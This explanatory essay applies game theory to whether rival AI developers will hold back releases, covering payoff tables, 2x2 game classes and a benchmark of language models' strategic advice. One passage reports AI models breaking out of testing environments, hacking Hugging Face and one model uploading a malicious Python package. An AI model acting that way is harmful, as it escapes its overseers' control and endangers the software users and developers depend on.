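# When two AI developers will both hold back: payoff structures and self-enforcing restraint

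## The release decision as a game between two developers

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence have to decide, every few months, when to release a new system. Releasing early wins customers, while waiting gives engineers time to find and repair dangerous faults. The value of each choice depends largely on whether the main competitor waits too. Game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent decisions, can be used to work out when two competitors will both wait, and whether they will keep waiting if no government or court makes them.

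The question became practical for AI companies in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (the American developer of the Claude models), called for a slower pace so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, list Sam Altman of OpenAI among the industry leaders who soon supported him. They say the obstacle is that each firm may expect that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

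The idea that rivals might restrain themselves comes from the study of war. Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that completely opposed interests are a special case, and that adversaries usually share an interest in avoiding outcomes that damage them both. Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* why they may fail to act on this shared interest. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so even states content with the status quo can end up arming against each other.

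### Four outcomes and four payoffs

Suppose that developers A and B each have a new system ready. Each can release it today or delay it for six months of safety work, and must choose without knowing the other's choice. A developer that releases today is racing, and one that delays is holding back. The delay counts as holding back only because it runs past the date the developer would choose based solely on its own commercial position, so a firm that waits because its product does not work yet does not qualify.

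Two choices each make four outcomes. The table gives A's payoff in each, in billions of dollars of profit. The figures are purely illustrative.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | R = 10 | S = 4 |
| A races | T = 14 | P = 8 |

The letters R, T, S and P stand for reward, temptation, sucker's payoff and punishment. If both wait, they split the market with sound products (R). If A releases alone, it picks up customers who would otherwise have gone to B (T). If A waits alone, it arrives six months late to a market B already holds (S). If both release today, they split the market but pay to repair faults in systems that customers already rely on (P). B's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down for safety hurts them competitively.

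A's *best response* to a choice by B is the choice that gives A the higher payoff. If B holds back, A gets 14 (T) by racing and 10 (R) by holding back, so it races. If B races, A gets 8 (P) by racing and 4 (S) by holding back, so it races again. Racing is therefore A's *dominant* choice, the best response to anything B might do. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 8 each, although they would get 10 each if both held back.

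A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other. In this game, the only one is for both developers to race. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* explains that such a pair is stable because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. A stable outcome can still be bad, and the AI Safety Book's textbook chapter *Game Theory* applies this point to AI races, which may carry on even when everyone in them agrees that they risk catastrophe.

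A game can also have more than one equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, so knowing the equilibria is not enough to predict where they will meet.

### What makes restraint self-enforcing

Mutual restraint is *self-enforcing* when neither developer would gain by abandoning it alone, even with no penalty from a court, regulator or other outsider. In a single round, this holds exactly when R is at least as large as T for both A and B. S and P determine what a developer does if it expects its rival to race, and so whether the two will ever reach mutual restraint.

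Suppose a law imposes a fine of 5 on any developer that releases before the six months are up. T falls from 14 to 9 and P from 8 to 3, while R and S stay at 10 and 4. Holding back is now dominant, but only as long as a regulator enforces the fine. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei considers legislation the only way to ensure that companies comply widely.

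External enforcement includes a statute with fines, a contract that a court will uphold, inspectors who can impose penalties, and sabotage by a third party. It does not include an inspector who can only report what he sees, because any punishment has to come from the rival who reads the report. Fudenberg and Koh give this role to "embedded evaluators", independent experts working inside a company. In their model, the evaluators make restraint easier to sustain because a firm learns sooner that its rival has begun to race.

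The rival's reaction, the loss of customers, and the fear of an accident that would ruin both companies all belong in the payoffs and do not count as external. If A releases early and B responds by dropping its own delay, B is a player making a move, though this kind of reaction requires a later round. Customers who leave after a bad launch are responding to the product and do not care whether A broke an understanding with B. The loss from an accident would follow from racing itself, without anyone deciding to impose it.

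Whether restraint based on a threat of sabotage is self-enforcing depends on who the players are. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals in which the United States and China would sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. If the players are the two states, this restraint is self-enforcing because the threat comes from a rival, whereas if they are two companies, it is enforced from outside the game by a government.

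### Choices that change the table

The arithmetic above is easy. Most mistakes happen earlier, in deciding what goes into the table, and the crudest is to leave out a cell. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned that neither might build. Yet he conceded that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before, which implies that R was better than P. Jervis thinks the omission strongly biased the analysis. An AI company makes the same error if it considers only what happens when it releases first, when its rival does, and when both release.

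Other choices are harder to spot. The rows below start from the release example and alter the set-up, again with illustrative figures.

| Set-up | R | T | S | P | Best response if the rival holds back | Best response if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month delay of public release | 10 | 14 | 4 | 8 | Race | Race |
| Same delay, but internal use continues | 10 | 12 | 9 | 8 | Race | Hold back |
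| Six-week delay, too short for the repairs | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 | Race | Race |
| Six-month delay, shared accident costing each developer 60 | 10 | 8 | −2 | −1 | Hold back | Race |
| Same accident, counted as a loss of 20 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 5 | Race | Race |

A developer can slow down by training a system later, using it less inside the company, or releasing it later. Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 concerned the first two. Lotz reports that the company delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research to make later models more capable.

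A table about public release covers neither step. In its second row, a developer delays the release but keeps using the system to speed up its own research. A developer that waits alone then loses sales but little research time, so S rises to 9, and the rival's lead is worth less, so T falls to 12. Racing is still the best response to restraint, but the best response to racing is now to hold back. In each equilibrium, one developer releases its system and the other uses its own privately, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium.

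The harm may also come before release. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, recalls that AI models have broken out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Delaying a release does not prevent accidents during testing. One part of Fudenberg and Koh's analysis also overlooks this risk. When they allow for capabilities that a firm keeps private, they assume that these create profit and risk only once the firm deploys them.

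A delay has to be long enough to be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of a safety threshold, which advances at its own steady rate. A pause reduces the risk gradually as safety catches up, and the time needed to close the gap equals the gap divided by the speed of safety progress. If the frontier is three months of full-speed development ahead, and safety advances at half that speed, closing the gap takes six months. After six weeks, three quarters of the gap would remain.

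That problem arises in the third row, where the repairs need more than six weeks. Both developers lose sales during a short delay that fixes nothing, so R falls to 7, below P. Each now prefers racing together to waiting together, so they have no common interest in this delay, although they have one in a delay of six months. Real developers face the harder problem of choosing a date, not simply yes or no. The stated length of a delay can also overstate how much a developer is holding back. Anthropic's postponement is for at least six weeks, but UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continues and that Amodei expects it to recover some of the lost time. He has also said he will extend the pause if he is not satisfied with security progress by January.

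**Whether the payoffs include a catastrophe.** The first three rows leave out any accident that would ruin both developers. Suppose such an accident cannot happen if both wait, has a 10% chance if one races and a 15% chance if both race, and would lower each developer's payoff by 60. The expected loss for each is then 6 when one races and 9 when both do. Subtracting these losses from the original payoffs gives the fourth row. R now exceeds T, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a developer that expects its rival to race still does slightly better by racing too.

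*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race of several rounds in which a company earns 1.0 per round if both develop safely, 2.4 if it alone is unsafe, 0.6 if it alone is safe, and 2.0 if both are unsafe. On these payoffs alone, unsafe development is dominant, and both companies earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe. The penalty for unsafe development comes only at the end of the race, as a chance that the company loses everything it has earned.

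*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes the risk that unsafe development makes a company lose everything. For companies that are either safe throughout or unsafe throughout, a company's total payoff before this risk is 59 if both are safe, 121.6 if it alone is unsafe, 5.4 if it alone is safe, and 68 if both are unsafe. The risk then scales down the totals for an unsafe company, 121.6 and 68. If constant unsafe development brings less than about a 51.5% chance of losing everything, mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Between about 51.5% and 92.1%, mutual safety is also an equilibrium, and above about 92.1% it is the only one. Someone who looked only at the payoffs per round would have predicted racing in every case.

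In that game, though, a safe company keeps its 5.4 even if the other has a disaster. A shared catastrophe lowers S as well as T and P. For a developer whose rival is already racing, the choice then depends on how much *extra* danger its own racing would add. If one racer is as dangerous as two, holding back while the rival races does not reduce the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues model two states and assume that each state's self-interest lies mainly in survival, prosperity and position in the international system. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and let the cost of losing control of a superintelligent system exceed 1, because otherwise their model would treat that disaster as no worse than subordination to the rival.

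The payoffs depend on whether the players are companies or states. A company that waits alone can go bankrupt, while a state that does so may fear domination by a rival power. The choice of players also changes what counts as enforcement, because a government that orders its own companies to wait is an outsider in a game between those companies but a player in a game between states. The common objection that China would carry on if America stopped is about states, so it is little help in predicting whether two American companies would both delay.

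People within a company may weigh the same accident differently. Fudenberg and Koh assume that disaster matters to firms only because it ends their profits, and they note that restraint would be easier to support if firms also took losses to society into account. In the last row of the table, the accident and its probabilities are unchanged, but the decision now rests with owners who can lose no more than their stake of 20. T is 12, R is 10, and racing is dominant again. A chief executive who put the loss at 60 would hold back as long as the rival did.

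Anthropic gained many new owners when it listed on the stock market, which UA.News dates to 19 November, eleven days before the company announced its delay. Its staff also disagree about the danger. Lotz cites reporting that some of them expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems, while Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Even if everyone in the company shared one ranking of outcomes, it might not last the length of a delay. Jervis observed that leaders of states cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path. Similarly, a company's board can replace its chief executive three months into a six-month delay.

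## Sorting the game by how each developer ranks the outcomes

Two executives may disagree about whether a solo release is worth $14 billion or $40 billion and still agree that it is better than both developers waiting. That ranking is often enough to analyze the game, because a best response depends only on which of two payoffs is larger. The equilibria therefore stay the same if the figures change but their order does not. An *ordinal* game records only the order in which each player ranks the outcomes, so, as *Navigating the Topology of 2x2 Games* (2010) points out, it represents a whole class of games with real payoffs.

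The ordinal game replaces each developer's payoffs with ranks, from 4 for the outcome that developer likes best to 1 for the outcome it likes least. In the original release example, T is 14, R is 10, P is 8 and S is 4, so A ranks them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Adding A's ranks to B's or comparing them makes no sense, because A's favourite outcome might be worth ten times as much to A as B's favourite is to B.

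### How many games there are

Without ties, a developer can rank four outcomes in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Combining each of A's rankings with each of B's gives 24 × 24 = 576 tables. Swapping a table's rows or columns doesn't change the game, so each game appears in four tables, which leaves 576 ÷ 4 = 144 different games.

It also makes no mathematical difference which developer is called A. Twelve of the 144 games are symmetric, meaning they look the same from both sides, and the other 132 form 66 mirror-image pairs. Counting each pair once gives 12 + 66 = 78 games, and *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) gives the same breakdown. The twelve symmetric games come from the 24 ways that two identical developers could rank R, T, S and P. If both developers swap the names of their actions, R swaps with P and T with S, so the 24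 rankings form 12 pairs.

Some sources cite 78 games and others 144, depending on whether they count a game and its mirror image as one game or two. The figure of 78 comes from *A Taxonomy of 2×2 Games*, which Anatol Rapoport and Melvyn Guyer published in 1966. Rapoport repeated it in *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr* (1967). David Robinson and David Goforth counted mirror images separately in their 2005 book *The Topology of the 2x2 Games* and got 144. *TMGBench* (2024), which tests how well language models reason about strategy, uses their 12-by-12 grid. *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) lists both figures.

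The names of the actions matter for a release decision, though. Mathematically, the ranking S > P > R > T is a prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed, because holding back is dominant and both developers would be better off if both raced. Mutual restraint is stable in this game but unstable in the usual prisoner's dilemma. An analysis of restraint therefore needs all 24 labelled rankings, even though they amount to only 12 symmetric games if the action names are ignored.

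The list grows if a developer can rank outcomes equally, for example by being indifferent between waiting together and releasing alone. There are then 75 ways to rank four outcomes, which gives 75 × 75 = 5,625 tables, and the same two simplifications reduce them to 726 games. (This is more than 5,625 divided by eight, about 703, because some tables look the same after the actions or the developers trade places.) *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025) divides the 726 into 78 games without ties and 648 with them.

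Adding a third action, such as a release to a few selected customers, makes a complete catalogue impractical. Williams, then a mathematics student at Portland State University, calculated that there are nearly two billion games for two players with three actions each, even excluding those with tied rankings.

### The six rankings that fit a race

Mutual restraint is a *strict* equilibrium when R > T for both developers, since each would then lose by abandoning it alone. Two identical developers could sustain mutual restraint in 12 of the 24 symmetric rankings, because swapping R and T turns each ranking with R > T into one with T > R, and vice versa.

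Most of the 24 rankings are odd descriptions of a race, and in many of them a developer wants its rival to race. If we assume instead that A always prefers B to hold back, whether A itself holds back (R > S) or races (T > P), each condition halves the number of rankings, leaving six. In the table below, each cell gives A's rank and then B's, with 4 the best.

| Game | Both hold back | Only A holds back | Only B holds back | Both race | Equilibria | Is mutual restraint stable? |
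|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | Both race | No, though both prefer it to mutual racing |
| Stag hunt, R > T > P > S | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | Both hold back; both race | Yes, but so is mutual racing |
| Chicken, T > R > S > P | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | Only A races; only B races | No |
| Deadlock, T > P > R > S | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 | Both race | No, and both prefer mutual racing |
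| Harmony, R > T > S > P | 4, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | Both hold back | Yes |
| Harmony, R > S > T > P | 4, 4 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | Both hold back | Yes |

The release examples in the previous section cover nearly all of these games. The six-month delay is a prisoner's dilemma. Letting the developers use their systems internally in the meantime raises S above P and turns it into chicken. The six-week delay that repairs nothing is a deadlock, and the shared accident costing each developer 60 makes a stag hunt. The fine of 5 for early release produces the harmony game in the fifth row. A fine of 11 would lower T to 3, below S at 4, and produce the harmony game in the last row.

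Racing is the dominant strategy in both a prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock, so an outside observer could not tell them apart from the developers' behavior. In a prisoner's dilemma, both developers would gain from a binding agreement to wait, and they race only because they lack one. In a deadlock, they would reject the agreement even if enforcing it cost nothing. The per-round payoffs in *Humans Are More Diverse* form a deadlock, leaving aside the penalty at the end of the race.

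The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can share a stag if they work together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. A developer with this ranking waits unless it expects the other to race, because waiting alone is its worst outcome. Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The worst outcome is a collision, which here means that both developers race, so a developer does better to wait if it is sure its rival will race, and to race if it is sure its rival will wait.

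Holding back is the dominant strategy in both harmony games, so the equilibrium is the same. The games differ in whether a developer would rather be the only one to race (T > S) or the only one to hold back (S > T), perhaps in the second case because a lone racer takes most of the blame for an accident.

Names for these games vary. Bryan Bruns proposed a consistent set in *Names for Games* (2015). He keeps "Harmony" for R > S > T > P, calls R > T > S > P "Concord" where Robinson and Goforth had "No Conflict", and prefers "Deadlock" to their "Anti-Prisoner's Dilemma". A developer that switches from racing to holding back improves its outcome by two ranks in Harmony and by one in Concord.

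### Predicted outcomes and stable outcomes

Rapoport and Guyer wanted to predict how people would play, which is a different question from whether an outcome is stable. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* describes their procedure for finding what they called a game's natural outcome. If both players have a dominant choice, they make it. If only one does, the other gives its best response. If neither does, the natural outcome is the one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other outcome is better for both players, provided there is only one. If there are several, each player picks the action whose worst result is less bad.

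For the prisoner's dilemma, the deadlock and the harmony games, this gives the equilibrium in the table. But the prisoner's dilemma is the only one of the 78 games in which two dominant choices lead to an outcome that is worse for both players than another.

In the stag hunt, neither developer has a dominant choice and mutual restraint is the only efficient outcome, so Rapoport and Guyer's rules predict that both will hold back. That puts the stag hunt in their "absolutely stable" category along with the harmony games. Bruns objects to calling such games free of conflict, because a player in a stag hunt has to risk its worst outcome to reach its best, and may well decline if it doubts the other player. He seems right, since a developer in a stag hunt has to consider what its rival intends, which a developer in a harmony game can ignore.

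Chicken has three efficient outcomes: both hold back, only A races, and only B races. Each developer therefore compares its worst results, which are S if it holds back and P if it races. Since S is better than P, the rules again predict that both will hold back. Yet each would gain by racing if the other held back. Rapoport and Guyer recognised this and placed chicken among games whose natural outcome is not an equilibrium. Two cautious developers might hold back for a while, each for fear that both will race, and an observer could easily mistake this for self-enforcing restraint. That restraint would end when either developer became confident that the other would not race.

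### When a rival's restraint does not help

The assumption behind the six rankings can fail. If B releases early, A may learn from B's mistakes, see which customers are interested, and let B argue with regulators first. A would then prefer waiting alone to waiting together, so S > R. If both developers rank the outcomes T > S > R > P, each still most prefers to release alone, but its second choice is for the rival to do so. Mutual restraint is then unstable, and both developers are better off if one of them goes ahead. Bruns calls this game Battle, short for the traditional "Battle of the Sexes", in which two people want to settle on one of two plans but disagree about which.

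T > P can also fail. If customers will buy only systems that work together, a developer may prefer releasing alongside a rival to releasing alone. Under the ranking R > P > T > S, which Bruns calls Assurance, it is an equilibrium for both developers to hold back and also for both to race, as in a stag hunt.

The test R > T still works in all these cases, and nine of the 18 rankings that violate the assumption pass it. But passing no longer implies that the developers want restraint. Under S > P > R > T, they are stuck holding back, even though both would be better off if neither did.

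### Neighbouring games

Robinson and Goforth arranged all 144 games so that similar ones sit next to each other. Two games are neighbours if swapping one player's top two, middle two or bottom two ranks turns one game into the other. The arrangement is often compared to the periodic table. The twelve symmetric games lie along the diagonal, and in every other cell the two players have different rankings. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, explains that swaps of the bottom two ranks link games into groups of four, swaps of the middle two join these groups into four layers, and swaps of the top two connect the layers.

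If both players swap the same two adjacent payoffs in their rankings, one symmetric game becomes another. The prisoner's dilemma has only three symmetric neighbours. Swapping T and R gives a stag hunt, swapping P and S gives chicken, and swapping R and P gives deadlock. Swapping P and S in the stag hunt, or T and R in chicken, gives the harmony game, R > T > S > P. Swapping T and S in the harmony game gives R > S > T > P.

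Getting from a prisoner's dilemma to harmony thus takes two exchanges, in either order. The order matters if the second may never happen. If a change in liability law first makes a solo release less profitable than waiting together, R overtakes T. Mutual restraint is then stable even without the second exchange, although mutual racing is too. If the developers instead first find a way to make waiting alone better than racing together, S overtakes P. They are then playing chicken, and mutual restraint is no more stable than before. Bruns notes that chicken is closer to harmony than the prisoner's dilemma is, and may be easier to solve.

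The map also helps in judging how much a mistake matters. *Game theory analysis when playing the wrong game* (2023) considers players who rank one adjacent pair of outcomes in the wrong order and so play a neighbouring game. An analyst who is confident of a prisoner's dilemma except for the order of P and S can still be sure that mutual restraint is unstable. If the doubt is about the order of T and R, that conclusion is also in doubt.

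### Two developers with different rankings

Real developers rarely rank the outcomes the same way. One may have more to lose from an accident, or a product that customers will wait for. Combining the six rankings for A with the six for B gives 36 tables, but there is no need to examine each. *Ising model versus normal form game* (2009) classifies games by comparing only the payoffs that decide a player's best responses. Comparing R with T gives a developer's best response to restraint, and comparing S with P gives its best response to racing.

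The two comparisons produce four *response types*. A developer always holds back if R > T and S > P, as in the harmony games. It always races if T > R and P > S, as in the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock. It matches its rival if R > T and P > S, as in the stag hunt, and does the opposite of its rival if T > R and S > P, as in chicken. The table gives the equilibria for all 16 pairs.

| | B always holds back | B always races | B matches | B does the opposite |
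|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A always holds back** | Both hold back | Only B races | Both hold back | Only B races |
| **A always races** | Only A races | Both race | Both race | Only A races |
| **A matches** | Both hold back | Both race | Both hold back; both race | None |
| **A does the opposite** | Only A races | Only B races | None | Only A races; only B races |

Mutual restraint is stable in the four pairs in which each developer either always holds back or matches its rival. In three of them, it is the only equilibrium. In the fourth, where both developers match, mutual racing is also stable, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

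Mutual restraint can fail even when one developer prefers it to every other outcome. Suppose a change in A's owners raises R above T for A, while B keeps its prisoner's dilemma ranking. Bruns labels this game Asym Dilemma. B races whatever A does, so A races too, even though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Someone who interviewed only A's executives would overestimate the chance of restraint.

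A developer that always holds back can also be exploited. When a developer with the harmony ranking R > T > S > P faces one with the chicken ranking, the chicken player races, confident that its rival will not follow, and gets its best outcome while the harmony player gets its second-worst. This game is sometimes called hegemony, and Bruns describes it as a kind of reverse exploitation because the player with the dominant choice is the one who suffers. If the harmony developer's rival has the stag hunt ranking instead, the rival holds back too. So whether one company's unconditional restraint encourages restraint by another depends on the other company's response type.

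If one developer has the ranking of a prisoner's dilemma and the other that of a deadlock, their two ranks in every cell add up to five, so any change that is better for one is worse for the other. This game is listed as Total Conflict in Bruns's chart. Both developers race. The first would prefer that both hold back and proposes talks, but the second prefers the race to mutual restraint and has no reason to attend.

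If one developer matches its rival's choice and the other does the opposite, no pair of choices is stable. Suppose both hold back. The one that does the opposite starts to race, the matcher follows, the other backs off, and the matcher backs off too, which returns them to where they began. A period of restraint in such a market would therefore be weak evidence that restraint will continue.

### How one benchmark uses the classes

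In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the ordinal classes to write test scenarios for AI models. They wanted to know whether models recommend actions that leave everyone worse off when two parties' interests partly conflict.

The researchers began with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. A language model, GPT-5.1, classified 604 of these as involving real strategic interaction between several parties. It also listed which of six games each risk could plausibly fit, and the researchers instructed it to be generous. It listed about three games per risk on average, giving 1,816 pairs of a risk and a game. GPT-5.1 then wrote a story for each pair, told once from each player's side, with two possible actions and whole-number payoffs between −10 and 10. It graded the stories for realism and for fit with the intended game, and the researchers kept the 1,535 that scored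 at least 8 out of 10 on both.

One of the stories is close to the case of two AI developers. The chief policy officer of an AI platform must decide whether to restrict lucrative but manipulative uses of its language model, such as mass political persuasion, while a competitor makes the same decision. The platform does best commercially if it alone loosens its rules (T), and second best if both restrict (R). If both loosen (P), the resulting scandals leave it worse off than if both had restricted, but still better off than if it had restricted alone (S). This ranking, T > R > P > S, makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

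A program checked whether the payoffs in every story followed the order that the intended game requires, and 1,530 stories passed. Two members of the research team also read 30 stories without seeing the payoffs and assigned the same game to 26 of them. These checks show that the stories are clear examples of their games, but not that the underlying risks have those payoffs, because GPT-5.1 generated the payoffs to fit a game it had already been given. If a typical risk can be written up as three different games, a verbal description of the risk seldom determines how each developer ranks the outcomes.

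Cobben and colleagues limited themselves to symmetric games to study the choice to cooperate separately from differences in power. They credit Rapoport and Guyer with 144 games, but Rapoport and Guyer counted 78. They divide the twelve symmetric games into six well-known ones and six "duals", obtained by exchanging T and S. They kept the well-known six because, they say, the duals are variations on the same tensions and researchers have given them less attention.

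The dual of the prisoner's dilemma is deadlock, once the actions are renamed. Leaving deadlock out is reasonable when testing whether models cooperate when cooperation is good for both sides, but it would be a mistake in a study of AI developers, where it matters a great deal whether they want mutual restraint at all. A risk that was really a deadlock would have to be labelled as another game in the benchmark, probably the prisoner's dilemma, which differs by one swap in the ranking. The benchmark's scenario counts therefore don't show how common each game is. Its version of Coordination also falls outside the twelve, because the two matching outcomes are tied.

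Fifteen models, the newest from late 2025, advised each player in turn. The table shows how often a model's two pieces of advice led to the outcome with the highest total payoff.

| Game | Scenarios | Average share reaching the highest total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% |
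| No Conflict | 28 | 100% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual cooperation in 98% of scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. When the researchers removed the stories and gave the models only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91% of the time. Much of the cooperation evidently came from the stories' subjects, such as weapons or elections, and little of it from the payoffs.

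In a further experiment with six models, the researchers added a message from the other party or a binding contract to each scenario. This improved results across all the games combined, but in chicken the collision rate rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. When told that the other side would swerve, the models often drove straight. That is the best response in chicken if the assurance is true, but it causes a collision if both sides receive the same assurance and act on it.

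This suggests that people who ask a model whether to delay a release could get different answers depending on whether they describe the situation in words or give the model a payoff table. It is not direct evidence about AI companies, because nobody has measured their payoffs and their boards may not follow a model's advice.

### What a ranking cannot tell

An ordinal class leaves out how large the payoffs are. Temptations of 10.1 and 1,000 both rank above a reward of 10, although a slight concern for reputation could overcome only the first. Size also affects which outcome is best for the two developers together. In chicken, mutual restraint has a higher total than a solo release only if 2R > T + S. Cobben and colleagues found that mutual restraint alone had the highest total in 61% of their chicken scenarios, and that a further 33% were exact ties. When they changed the payoffs at random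 without changing their order, the outcome with the highest total changed in 67% of the trials. It never changed in the stag hunt, because both players rank the same outcome first.

Ranks also cannot be combined with probabilities. In the stag hunt from the previous section, R is 10, T is 8, P is −1 and S is −2. Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8 to A on average, and racing is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 7.1, so A holds back. Now let S be −200, because a developer that holds back alone would go bankrupt. The game is still a stag hunt because the ranking is unchanged, but holding back is now worth −11 on average, so A races. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium in both versions, but in the second A would need to be almost certain that B will hold back before doing so itself.

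Ranking the outcomes this way leaves out time. Each developer chooses once, at the same moment as its rival, and the game ends. The ranks are the same whether A would discover B's early release within a week or after a year, and whether or not the two companies will face the same decision again with their next models. Cobben and colleagues acknowledge that their one-round games exclude repeated play, in which reputation and reciprocity can sustain cooperation. A prisoner's dilemma played once between AI developers ends in racing, but the same two companies may release several systems a year and can respond each time to what the other has done.

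## Which ranking applies to AI: prisoner's dilemma, trust dilemma or another

Two developers need the threat of later retaliation to hold back only if each would do better in a single round by racing alone than by waiting together. Writers on AI races disagree about whether this is the case. Many call the race a prisoner's dilemma, while others call it a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. A few describe what amounts to chicken or a deadlock without using those terms.

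These views differ on three comparisons. T exceeds R if winning alone is worth the added risk, P exceeds S if racing still helps once the rival is racing, and R exceeds P if the benefits of mutual delay outweigh its drawbacks.

| Ranking | Racing while the rival waits | Racing once the rival races | Waiting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S | Worth the added risk | Helps | Better than racing together |
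| Trust dilemma, R > T > P > S | Not worth the added risk | Helps | Better than racing together |
| Chicken, T > R > S > P | Worth the added risk | Makes things worse | Better than racing together |
| Deadlock, T > P > R > S | Worth the added risk | Helps | Worse than racing together |
| Harmony, R > T > S > P | Not worth the added risk | Makes things worse | Better than racing together |

The answers depend largely on how decisive a lead is, whether the winner can control what it has built, and whether one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster. Most authors have the United States and China in mind, and their answers do not always hold for two companies.

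### Why the race looks like a prisoner's dilemma

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before arguing against it. AGI here means AI that at least equals the most competent humans in every kind of intellectual work. Supporters of a race assume that someone can build AGI soon, and that whoever controls it while rivals do not will have a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough to dominate the world. They also assume that a country's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is already racing or probably will be.

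On these assumptions, racing alone is the best outcome and holding back alone is the worst. Many supporters also admit that AGI is dangerous, which makes holding back together better than racing together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign 4 to racing alone (T), 3 to holding back together (R), 2 to racing together (P) and 0 to holding back alone (S), but treat only the order as meaningful.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes a social media post that reads, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." The essay sums up the argument as "if we don't build it, then they will", where "they" could be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China. This list groups companies with a state, although losing to OpenAI and losing to China are very different outcomes for Anthropic.

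A player in a prisoner's dilemma races even when certain that the rival will wait, so it does not need to assume that the rival is racing. Someone who would stop if the rival stopped ranks waiting together above winning alone, and is therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma. "They will build it anyway" is a reason to race in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, so telling the two apart requires asking what the speaker would do if the rival stopped.

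A different argument for the prisoner's dilemma is based on relative power. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) suppose that a country's payoff is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how much the rival's capability hurts the country. They call the resulting game a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose that racing adds one unit to a country's capability. Then R is 0, T is 1, S is −ψ and P is 1 − ψ. Racing adds one unit to a country's payoff whatever its rival does, so it is dominant for any ψ. But waiting together beats racing together only if ψ is greater than 1. At ψ = 2, mutual racing gives each country −1, so both would prefer mutual waiting. At ψ = 0.5, mutual racing gives each country 0.5, which is better than the 0 from mutual waiting, so the game is a deadlock.

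The argument therefore holds only if countries mind a rival's gain more than they value an equal gain of their own. That may be true of two states that fear conquest, but it is harder to believe of two companies in a growing market, where each can profit from a better product even if the other's improves too. A shared danger could still make mutual racing worse than mutual waiting at a lower ψ, but the reason would then be the danger rather than relative power.

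### Is winning alone worth the added risk?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the supporters of racing have the payoffs wrong, and they correct them in three steps.

| Step | R | T | S | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Count the catastrophic risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Doubt that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | R and T tie |
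| Add the gains from cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Trust dilemma |

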